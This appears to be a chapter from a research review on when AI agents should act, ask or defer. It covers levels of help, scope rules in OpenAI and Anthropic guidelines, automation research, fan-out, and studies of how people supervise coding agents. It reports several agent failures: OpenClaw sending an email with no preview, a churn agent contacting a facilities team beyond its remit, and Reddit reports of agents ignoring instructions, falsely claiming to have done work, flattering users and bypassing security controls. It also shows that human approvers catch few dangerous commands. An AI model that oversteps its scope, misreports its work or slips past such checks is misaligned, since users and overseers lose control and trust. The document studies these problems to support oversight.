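Users also wanted some rules that no calculation could override. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. A user could make Friday ask her in the last five minutes before a meeting, whatever the model recommended. The developers pooled ten such rules from all the users, which together removed 1,180 of the 2,760 situations in the version of the model they tested. That still left Friday with many choices, and no single user was able or willing to write ten rules.

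A simpler method is sometimes enough. The assistants also held auctions to choose who would present at research meetings, and had to decide when to stop taking bids. Because these meetings were much alike, the developers replaced the full model with three lines of code that gave the group's leader some time to decide, then made the decision automatically. When they replayed three recorded auctions, the short program closed them within a few hours of when the full model had, a small difference given that people had days to bid. The architect's assistant might use a fixed rule for routine appointments and keep the calculations for errands where the stakes vary.

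### A robot that asks and keeps working

In *Robot, Asker of Questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) studied what they call collaborative control, in which a remote robot asks a person for help as it works. The questions concern perception and reasoning, where the robot's own abilities are limited. For example, it might ask whether the thing ahead is a rock or a clump of grass. If the person doesn't answer, the robot continues with its own plan. It can also disregard an answer it judges unhelpful.

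A robot that works as a person's partner must be able to look after itself without her help. Fong (2002) contrasts this partnership with "a supervisor dictating to a subordinate". The two differ mainly in who starts the conversation. A person who sends a robot to survey a field still chooses the field and answers for the result, so she remains its supervisor even if the robot asks most of the questions.

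Fong and colleagues watched and interviewed people as they worked with the system. They found that human help was a limited resource that needed careful management, and that the dialogue helped people understand what the robot was having trouble with. The expected-utility calculation can easily miss this benefit of asking. Even if the answer doesn't change what the robot does next, the person learns where it struggles and can give it a better task next time.

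Continuing without an answer is sensible if the robot can drive round a possible rock, but it would be a bad rule for the seabed vehicle when deciding whether to pull on a loose bracket with its arm. The vehicle could instead use a timed veto for steering round an obstacle and wait for approval before touching anything. Fixed rules like these can't do everything a strategy can. Scerri and colleagues pointed out that a robot like Fong's would need more complex reasoning about when to transfer control if the person might be unavailable.

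An agent is also less likely to get a prompt answer when other agents are asking questions. Fong applied collaborative control to one operator with several robots, whose questions compete for her attention. Scerri and colleagues noted that their model left this out because it treated each decision in isolation. If eight agents each calculate that the architect will probably answer within five minutes, and all eight ask at once, most of them will be wrong.

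### Do the older methods suit language-model agents?

Mirsky and colleagues, writing on behalf of researchers in multi-agent systems, argue that developers of today's AI agents have neglected this earlier work. An agent carrying out a long task has to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for slow answers and actions already under way. Scerri's group and others worked on these problems, and Mirsky and colleagues propose governing modern agents with the same kinds of decision rule.

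The rules would need some additions for language-model agents. Friday had a short list of actions with fairly predictable effects, but a language-model agent may call a tool whose result it can't predict. It has to consider whether it can reverse the action and whether it has permission. Mirsky and colleagues also want the software around the model to keep a record of unfinished commitments. If the railway's website fails halfway through an exchange, the assistant should tell the architect that she has no valid ticket instead of just repeating the request.

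Language models could in turn help with a weakness of the older systems, which required engineers to describe every situation by hand. The assistant's model could infer from the client's reply that the architect may no longer want to travel. A separate program could then store that interpretation with the evidence for it and apply the decision rule. Separating these steps would let a person see whether a bad decision came from misreading the reply or from setting the wrong threshold.

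Mirsky and colleagues warn that guarantees that hold in a mathematical model may fail if the agent misinterprets language, lacks important information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. Friday's user answered by choosing from a list in a dialogue box, but the architect might answer "fine, whatever's easiest", and the assistant would then have to work out what she had authorised. Asking also doesn't help if the person lacks the time, knowledge or context to answer well.

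Their report argues for combining the two approaches but doesn't test the combination. A good test would count both missed and needless questions and weigh them by how much value each loses. In a set of 100 errands, the assistant's obvious next step might be right in 80 cases and unwanted in 20. With the values from the first example, a needless question loses 0.2, because asking about a wanted action is worth 0.8 instead of 1. A missed question loses 3.9, because the assistant gets −4 instead of the −0.1 it would have got by asking.

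| Assistant | Needless questions | Missed questions | Loss | Loss if the action can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 80 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Never asks | 0 | 20 | 78 | 8 |
| Asks selectively | 10 | 5 | 21.5 | 4 |

The selective assistant asks in 15 of the 20 cases where it should and in only 10 of the 80 where it needn't. If mistakes are serious, it still does worse than the assistant that always asks. If the action can be undone, so that a missed question loses only 0.4, the selective assistant is easily the best, and even never asking is better than always asking. A single score for "asks at the right time" would hide this difference. The table also assumes that the architect reads the eightieth needless question as carefully as the first, and she may well not.

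### What if the probabilities are wrong?

All of these rules assume that the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that when it estimates a 90% chance that the person wants something, she wants it about nine times in ten. An agent can follow the rules perfectly and still do harm if its estimates are too high.

LookOut shows how this could happen. Its developers first trained it on about 500 messages that were relevant to scheduling and 500 that weren't. If only one message in ten in a user's inbox is relevant, a program that still assumes an even split will overestimate the chance that a message is relevant. An estimate of 96% means odds of 24 to 1, but the true odds would be nine times lower, about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%.

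An assistant with this fault and a threshold of 95% would act. Over 100 such cases, it would take 73 wanted actions and 27 unwanted ones, for a total of

73 × 1 − 27 × 4 = −35

Asking each time would have scored about 56, and even doing nothing would have been better than acting. LookOut kept learning from each user's email, which could have corrected some of this error, but Horvitz doesn't report how well its probabilities matched what people wanted.

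Language models have a similar problem, although the cause may be different. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish between the confidence a system expresses and its ability to tell its correct judgements from its incorrect ones. If an assistant says it is "fairly sure" about everything, the decision rule cannot use that confidence to choose when the assistant should act, ask or hand back control, even if the assistant is right most of the time.

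An assistant's calibration is hardest to check when its mistakes would do the most harm. If the harm from an unwanted action is rated 20 instead of 4, the threshold for acting rises from 95% to 99%. To use that threshold, the developer has to know whether the assistant is right 95% or 99% of the time in such cases. In 50 trials, an assistant that is right 95% of the time has more than a one in four chance of making at most one mistake, so the developer could easily take it for one that is right 99% of the time. Few people would let an assistant make 50 decisions with such high stakes just to test it.

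Scerri and colleagues also guessed at how much it mattered to postpone a meeting or keep people waiting. They then varied these values to see how much Friday's behaviour changed. Near the values they had chosen, it changed little, so small errors wouldn't have mattered. In other ranges a small change sometimes had a large effect, and they warned that other applications might need values in those ranges. Their model also assumed that a user who answered was right, but people can be wrong, as the remote agent was who told a Waymo car that the school bus ahead had no active signals.

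Making actions reversible is often easier than improving the estimates. If the penalty for an unwanted action is only 0.5, the overconfident assistant scores 73 − 13.5 = 59.5 over the same 100 cases, slightly more than it would by asking. For actions that can't be undone, a fixed rule such as "always ask before cancelling a non-refundable ticket" is safer than a threshold, because it doesn't depend on the probability the assistant calculates. The assistant will sometimes ask the architect an unnecessary question, but she can answer it in a few seconds.

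## How far may an agent go beyond its instructions?

The architect tells her assistant, "Exchange Thursday's train ticket for the 7:40 on Tuesday." The assistant finds that the 7:40 leaves her only four minutes to change trains, and that missing the connection would make her an hour late for the client. It could exchange the ticket as she asked, choose an earlier train, or tell her about the connection and wait for her reply.

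An agent can decide when to ask a question by weighing probabilities and consequences. But even an assistant that is almost certain the earlier train is better needs to know whether it has the authority to make that choice.

### Five levels of help

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify help by how far the agent departs from what the person delegated. The table applies their five levels to the architect's request.

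| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the person delegated | Exchanges the ticket for the 7:40 |
| Overhelp | More than she delegated, without changing her plan | Exchanges the ticket for the 7:40 and books a taxi from the station |
| Critical help | Achieves the result she wanted by a different plan | Books the 7:10, which gives her longer to change trains |
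| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Books the 7:10 and a taxi |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest she hadn't considered, without doing what she delegated or fully achieving its result | Cancels the ticket and arranges a video call, because she has a deadline on Tuesday evening |

The level of help depends on both the request and what the assistant does. If the architect had said "Get me to the client by ten on Tuesday", booking the 7:10 would have been literal help, because open delegation leaves the choice of train to the assistant.

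The levels of help don't show whether the agent had authority to act. The taxi is overhelp, but it is within scope if she has allowed 400 euros for trains and taxis. Literal help is outside the scope if the exchange she asked for brings the total to 410 euros, which is over her limit.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also describe agents that help without any request. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper, calls deciding whether, when and how to help this way the "activation problem". In its example, a personal assistant detects, within a short time, a critical warning from a system at work, a burst of messages about a school event, and a sign that its user hasn't moved for hours. Each may deserve her attention, but an assistant that interrupts her three times has failed even though it missed nothing. The paper proposes a standing mandate that the user can revoke, which would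 at least give her a standard for judging unrequested help.

People want more than literal help because their requests can be mistaken. The architect may ask for something that is impossible, defeats its own purpose, harms her other goals, or could be done a better way. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a really helpful agent must sometimes oppose the request, "either proposing or directly executing" something else.

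But initiative makes the agent less predictable. If the assistant always books the train the architect names, she can tell a colleague to meet her on the 7:40 without checking the ticket. If it sometimes books a better train, she has to check every time, so initiative that saves her effort on one decision can add work to all the others.

### When help causes a conflict

A collaborative conflict arises when an agent understands a request but departs from it to help the person more. For example, if an architect asks for a ticket for the 7:40 and the assistant books the 7:10 instead, they are in conflict even though both are trying to get her to the client on time.

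Most of these conflicts end quickly, because the agent means to help and the person has usually entitled it to take some initiative. Entitlement here means that both know she has committed not to oppose the help or be surprised by it. The commitment may be explicit or implicit. For example, if the assistant has moved her to an earlier train three times and she thanked it each time, it has some grounds for doing so again.

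A conflict can become serious because the agent's initiative harms the person's goals. The agent may change one part of a plan without considering the rest. Suppose the architect and her colleague plan to rehearse their presentation on the 7:40. If the assistant moves only the architect to the 7:10, they can't rehearse together. It might also book a taxi when the client is already sending a car, which would only waste money. The person may also disagree about what the action will achieve, perhaps because she knows that engineering works delay the 7:10 every Tuesday.

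Role and status can also make a conflict serious. The assistant may be right about the trains but lack permission to change her plans. A firm might let an experienced assistant rearrange a partner's travel but expect a new one to ask. Better information about trains wouldn't settle this conflict, because the objection is to who made the decision. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that this kind of conflict goes beyond their analysis of plans, but it seems closest to what users of a recent AI agent complained about.

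### An email that nobody checked

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The researchers supplied invented documents and a test email account. After each task, the students rated the agent on seven scales from 1 to 5 and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. The table gives the average ratings on three of the scales.

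| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing the students a draft. All 20 commented that it hadn't asked first, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. They wanted the agent to ask first significantly more for the email than for any other task. The assignment had higher stakes, since a mistake could mean submitting the wrong version, but few students wanted the agent to ask before checking it. This is probably because OpenClaw only identified the right file, and the student could look at it before submitting.

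Pochampally and colleagues call this pattern delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the task competently but regrets that it acted without her authorisation. They distinguish it from the surprise pilots can feel when cockpit automation does something correct but unexpected. Those pilots are confused about what the system did, whereas the students knew that OpenClaw had sent an email.

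The levels of help don't predict this regret. The task was to write and send an email, so sending it was literal help. One student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a person to review it, in case there was something to add or leave out. Evidently, people can tell an agent to send something and still expect to see it first.

In the scheduling task, OpenClaw did overhelp by saving the schedule in a file as well as replying in the chat, which surprised 8 of the 20 students. One complained that it "failed to mention" the file. The researchers concluded that the students minded not being told about the file more than the file itself, so a sentence saying where it was might have been enough.

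The study provides stronger evidence that people want to check certain actions than that they regret delegating them. None of the seven scales measured regret. The researchers inferred it from the comments and the wish to approve actions, but someone can want a preview next time without regretting this email. The email also had the lowest success rating, so the students may have trusted the agent less partly because of how it wrote. An email is also both hard to undo and visible to someone else, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't show which of these mattered more. The design also can't show whether students would want the same approvals after using such an agent for a year.

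### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles on scope and side effects for agents that act in the world, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes on later updates, up to August 2026, list no change to these principles, though they mention small edits without describing them.

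OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. The assistant first lists its plan, which includes three nights at a hotel near Canary Wharf, a 24-hour deadline and a total budget of $4,000, which the user hadn't mentioned. The user can then approve every booking within that budget with a single "yes".

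The model may not act outside the agreed scope, and "no exceptions apply", even if the action seems to be in the user's best interest. Instead, it should tell the user and ask for a wider scope. Every scope must also have a time limit, and any sub-agents must work within the same scope.

Even within the scope, OpenAI wants models to avoid unnecessary side effects and prefer easily reversible actions. When a user asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails, the recommended reply suggests archiving them instead, so that she can recover any she needs, and asks before doing so. Archiving them without asking would be critical help.

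OpenAI also wants its models to follow the intention behind an instruction. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models acting as agents should fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the world. But a model may not adopt an aim just because it would benefit the user. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model can suggest what to say to him but must never message him on its own initiative. This rules out most hyper-critical help unless the user agrees to it.

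Agents also come across instructions from other people. Suppose the client replies, "Tuesday is fine. Use the side entrance, and please send me your cost estimates." By default, OpenAI gives no authority to text that a model finds through its tools, such as emails and web pages. In October 2025, it clarified that such text can sometimes have implicit authority if following it matches the user's intention and avoids unintended side effects. The assistant could therefore add the side entrance to the calendar entry, but it should ask the architect before sending the estimates.

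Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. It wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to consider a person's underlying goals and unstated standards. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic also wants Claude to stay within what people have asked and authorised it to do, and to raise any doubts but leave the decision to them.

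On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid waiting for a person. Claude might ask a question and carry on with other work, or make its choices easy to see and reverse. It should be most willing to pause just before a potentially destructive action.

OpenAI and Anthropic agree on most of this. Both want a model to look beyond the literal words of its instructions, to suggest a different course instead of quietly taking it, and to be most careful with irreversible actions. They differ mainly in how they set the boundary. OpenAI wants something close to a contract, with a budget, an expiry time and a record that software can check. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and rely on the model's judgement, although it accepts that rules make behaviour more predictable.

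Applying OpenAI's stricter rule still takes judgement, because part of the scope may be implicit. The architect and her assistant might agree on 400 euros and a Friday deadline without settling whether moving the meeting includes telling her colleague. One of them has to decide that before a rule against exceptions can help.

### Do the models follow these rules?

Both companies acknowledge that their models may not always behave as these documents describe. OpenAI said in the 2025 Model Spec that it was training its models to follow the document, but that the models in its products did not yet fully reflect it. When OpenAI tested several models against its Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models had overall compliance scores in the mid-to-high 80s. But the test covered only text-based interactions, and OpenAI still planned to extend it to agentic settings. A good score is therefore weak evidence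 that a model with access to a travel account will keep to its budget.

The scores also don't show whether OpenAI's approach works better than Anthropic's. To compare the two, researchers would have to give both companies' models the same tasks and limits.

### Should an agent do only what it was asked?

If a person knows that her agent will do only what she asked, she can predict what will happen. If something goes wrong, she can look at her instruction to find out why. For many routine tasks, this is a good reason to prefer an agent that follows instructions literally.

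Doing only what was asked fails when the request no longer serves its purpose. Suppose an architect's client emails at noon to cancel Tuesday's meeting. Five minutes later, the architect, who hasn't seen the email, asks her assistant to exchange her ticket for the 7:40. An assistant that does only what she asked will buy her a non-refundable ticket for travel to a meeting that has been cancelled.

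A defender of literal help could say that the assistant may always report a problem, as long as it doesn't replace the user's plan with its own. This position is much better, but it goes beyond literal help because the user didn't ask for a report. To notice a problem, the assistant also has to compare the request with the purpose behind it.

### Should it serve the person's underlying aims?

The alternative is to let the agent do whatever best serves the person's aims. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives an example that shows the danger, although the company uses it to argue for transparency. A person asks an agent to "reduce customer churn", or lose fewer customers. The agent finds that churn is 40% higher among customers whose sales representatives work in a noisy open-plan area, so it asks the facilities team to assess the noise and proposes moving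 desks.

The agent may have misunderstood the cause. Perhaps the company puts its newest representatives in the open-plan area, and customers leave because the staff are inexperienced. Moving the desks would then disrupt the office without keeping any more customers.

Even if noise is the cause, the manager who wanted less churn may have no authority over desks. Almost everything a company does could affect churn, including its prices and whom it employs, so an agent that may do anything to serve this aim has almost no limits. By the same reasoning, the architect's assistant could offer the client a discount because the architect wants to keep the client.

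An agent that properly understood the manager's aims would arguably have asked her first, because those aims include not upsetting the facilities team. But the agent would have to infer every such limit correctly, and it probably has more data about customers than about who is allowed to move desks.

### Does proposing the change resolve the conflict?

In both cases, the agent does better if it proposes a change and lets the person decide. The assistant can write, "The client has cancelled Tuesday. Do you still want the ticket?" The agent working on churn can send the manager its figures before it contacts anyone else, and she can tell it that the staff in the noisy area are new. A proposal lets the person use what the agent has found without giving up the decision, so it removes the conflict over roles. It also lets the person mention things the agent doesn't know, such as the colleague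 on the 7:40.

The agent must make the proposal to its supervisor, though. The churn agent proposed moving desks, but it told the facilities team, who might take this as a request from the manager and start work. OpenAI counts sending an email as a side effect, and a message to a third party can commit the supervisor to something even if it contains only a suggestion.

Sometimes an agent can't prepare a good proposal without such a message. For example, the assistant may need to know whether the client would accept a video call before suggesting one to the architect. But if it asks, the client may conclude that the architect would rather not come. It may be better to give the architect an incomplete proposal and let her decide whether to ask.

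A proposal also works only if the architect answers in time. If the 7:10 has one seat left and she is asleep, the assistant may lose the seat while it waits. It could reserve a refundable seat if the scope she set allows this. She could also authorise the change beforehand: "If the connection is tight, take any train that arrives by 9:30 and costs less than 100 euros." The assistant could then book the 7:10 without exceeding its instructions, provided the train meets those conditions.

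Pochampally and colleagues suggest standing permissions for each type of action. For example, an agent might always ask before sending emails, never ask before searching files, and ask once about writing files and remember the answer. They recognise that with too many settings, people might allow everything or almost nothing. They didn't test these permissions, or whether a preview would have prevented the regret, but 15 of the 20 students wanted better previews and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts.

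When an agent proposes a change, the user decides whether to make it, even if the agent is right. Suppose the assistant suggests a video call because of Tuesday's deadline, and the architect says she would rather travel. The assistant should book the train, even if she then misses the deadline. If it keeps repeating the suggestion, or shows her only the slowest trains, it is no longer leaving the decision to her.

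## How well can people supervise what they have delegated?

A supervisor who approves plans, vetoes actions and answers questions has to notice when something is wrong and know what to do about it. People often do this badly, and several lines of evidence suggest that they do it worse as the automation improves. Most of that evidence comes from control rooms and simulators, but in 2026 companies and researchers also published figures on how people supervise coding agents.

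### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered how automating an industrial plant changes its operators' work. Designers who think of people as unreliable automate everything they can. The operator is left with the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and she also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. Automation therefore removes the easy parts of her job and leaves her with less practice for the hard parts.

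An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new output level with few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, and Bainbridge points out that an expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator may also be unable to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. Yet operators normally take over when the plant is behaving strangely, so they need more skill than usual just then.

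The operator also lacks recent knowledge of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failed computer in a hurry has to act without that preparation. Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and their successors wouldn't have that experience.

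Monitoring is also hard. According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators can rely on an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, she can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

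Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. If shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice with real faults.

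This argument rests mainly on how industrial plants work, with support from a few studies, and some of it depends on the task. An architect who hasn't booked a train for a year will be a little slow at it, but she won't have lost a delicate physical skill. She is more likely to have lost track of what her assistant has promised the client.

### Experiments on losing track

In human-factors research, "situation awareness" is a person's grasp of what is happening and what will probably happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. In some conditions, they decided alone or with the program's advice. In others, the program acted only if they consented, acted unless they stopped it, or made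 every decision itself.

The program then failed and the participants had to carry on without it. Low situation awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive thinking. Someone choosing a route has to work out why it is better than the others, but can skip that step when a program chooses. The harm they measured was a delay, which matters far more to a pilot than to someone rebooking a train.

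Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) studied this question with a telerobot, measuring performance in normal operation and after failures. The National Academies report summarizes this line of research, in which people shared simulated tasks with different levels of automation. Greater automation may reduce workload in normal conditions, but it makes people less aware of the situation, so they are more likely to fail when they have to recover manually. Intermediate levels gave people better awareness than full automation did, though generally not enough to overcome the problem. Automation also frees people to do other things, and they then pay even less attention to the machine.

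*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the data from 18 experiments. It compared degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task, such as deciding instead of only gathering information, or does more within a stage. With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better in routine operation and the people had less work, but performance was worse when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The damage was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. For the architect, that would be the step from an assistant that ranks the trains to one that picks a train for her.

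The lumberjack effect isn't in itself a reason to automate less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a highly automated system scores 90 in normal running and 30 after a failure, while a less automated one scores 75 and 60. If the automation fails in 1% of cases, the averages are

0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 30 = 89.4

0.99 × 75 + 0.01 × 60 = 74.85

so the highly automated system is better overall, and would remain so until failures made up a third of all cases. But if a badly handled failure could kill someone, its score would be far lower than 30, and the less automated system could come out ahead even when failures are rare.

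### Do professionals show the same effect?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex technology differs in kind from simple technology and behaves in ways nobody can deduce from its parts. They would rather study complex work directly and base design principles on what they find. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear in realistic work. Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect.

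A trained crew has procedures, alarms and colleagues, any of which could help it recover where one person in a laboratory would not. This would limit how far the 18 experiments apply. But the lumberjack effect concerns what people do when automation fails, so a study has to include real failures to test it. Professional operators are also hard to recruit, and a small study can easily miss a difference that exists.

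Research on driving is also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some earlier studies found a poor level of mental workload when a car partly drove itself, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. It seems safest to expect the effect but not to assume its size. People who use AI agents at work may be closer to the laboratory participants than to a control-room crew, since hardly any of them practise handling the agent's failures.

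### How many agents can one person handle?

If an agent can work alone for a while, its supervisor can use the time to attend to others. Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can handle the fan-out. In its simplest form,

fan-out = time an agent can be left alone / time each interaction takes + 1

Suppose each agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of its supervisor's time. While one works, she can see to five others, and then the first needs her again. The fan-out is

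20 / 4 + 1 = 6

A revised formula adds the time an agent spends waiting for her. If each one also waits 4 minutes before she gets to it, the result is

20 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5

or three agents in practice.

The revised formula counts the wait as time the supervisor spends. This is right if she spends those 4 minutes finding the agent's question and remembering what it was doing. If the agent is queuing while she deals with the others, she could have seven agents, each on a cycle of 28 minutes. But on average only five would be working at any moment, the same as with six, so adding the seventh would make agents queue without getting more work done.

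Both formulas use averages, but real requests tend to arrive together. They also assume that the agents are alike, that their tasks are separate, and that the supervisor has nothing else to do. If one agent's delay holds up another, she has to think about both at once. She also needs time to understand the state of a task before she can act on it. If this took 15 minutes per task, as it sometimes did for Bainbridge's operators, the fan-out would fall to 20 / (4 + 15) + 1, or about two.

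Leaving an agent alone for longer doesn't help as much as the formula suggests, because there is then more to check. If a coding agent runs for an hour instead of 20 minutes and each review still takes 4 minutes, the fan-out rises from 6 to 16. But if an hour's work takes 15 minutes to review, the fan-out falls to 60 / 15 + 1 = 5.

A more serious omission is that the formula doesn't measure the quality of supervision. If the supervisor clicks "approve" after five seconds without reading, her fan-out is 20 × 60 / 5 + 1 = 241. We can therefore conclude little from a high ratio, such as Waymo's roughly 43 robotaxis per remote agent on duty, unless we also know how often the agents' answers are right. In the RoboFlag game, participants with eight robots no longer benefited from the more flexible interfaces. The National Academies list managing several AI systems at once as a research gap.

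One engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* opens three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he goes back to reviewing each action. He is one satisfied customer, so his example can't show how many agents most people manage. Still, it seems sensible to pay more attention to work that affects other people, as he does.

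### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by about 750 sessions.

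Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how small the difference is, and concludes that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

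The figures fit both readings. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one, but someone who has switched on automatic approval can only interrupt, so we would expect her to interrupt more often even if she paid no closer attention. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start. Nor does an interruption rate show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Claude classified the reasons for a large sample of interruptions, and the most common was to supply missing context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

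People seem to supervise harder work less closely. When Anthropic looked at agents that other companies had built on its models, it saw some form of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude Code partly made up for this by asking more than twice as many questions on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, though Anthropic acknowledges that some of its questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

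The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A small share of users were therefore leaving Claude alone long enough that they could do something else.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic published more evidence of this in August 2026, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them.

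A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful reading, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The contrast with plans suggests more strongly that people aren't reading the commands, although a plan also gives them more to disagree about. Many users had reduced the number of requests they saw. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

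Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous command. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on code in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate automatic check, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones.

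The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester approved | Tester refused |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |

If a person and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943, only six more than the classifier alone. They would still have missed 110.

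The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on but about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. We would expect this decline from Bainbridge's argument about monitoring. A failure to understand the commands doesn't easily explain it, since the testers presumably understood them at least as well later in the session.

The 13.6% isn't a reliable estimate for everyday work. The testers weren't protecting their own code, and they may have assumed that nothing in an artificial environment could do harm. Anthropic was also testing a feature it wanted to make the default. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain after substantial corrections for these problems.

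Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it can't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

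### What users report going wrong

To study failures from the user's side, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models. They looked at how an agent had behaved, such as exceeding its task or falsely claiming to have done something, and excluded cases where it couldn't solve the problem. They read a sample themselves, used a language model to look for kinds of failure they had missed, and arrived at 23 categories, which they call MANDATE.

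A language model then classified all the posts and found 6,623 instances of failure in 4,367 of them. When the researchers compared its labels with their own for 95 posts, about 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures they had labelled. The most common complaints were that an agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of instances), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%) or departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan (11.5%).

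There were 276 reports of an agent taking a consequential step without asking and 81 of an agent asking when it should have carried on. People are probably more likely to report a deleted database than ten needless questions, so we can't conclude from these counts that the first error is more than three times as common as the second.

To find out how common the failures were, the researchers surveyed 73 people who often delegate to AI agents. Each person read short scenarios about five categories of failure and said whether they had experienced each one. Between 14 and 17 people rated each category. The table compares some of their answers with the Reddit reports.

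| Failure | Share of Reddit instances | Had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs on without making progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounds more certain than it should | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposes private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Gives way to the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Flatters or apologises too much | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypasses a security control | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

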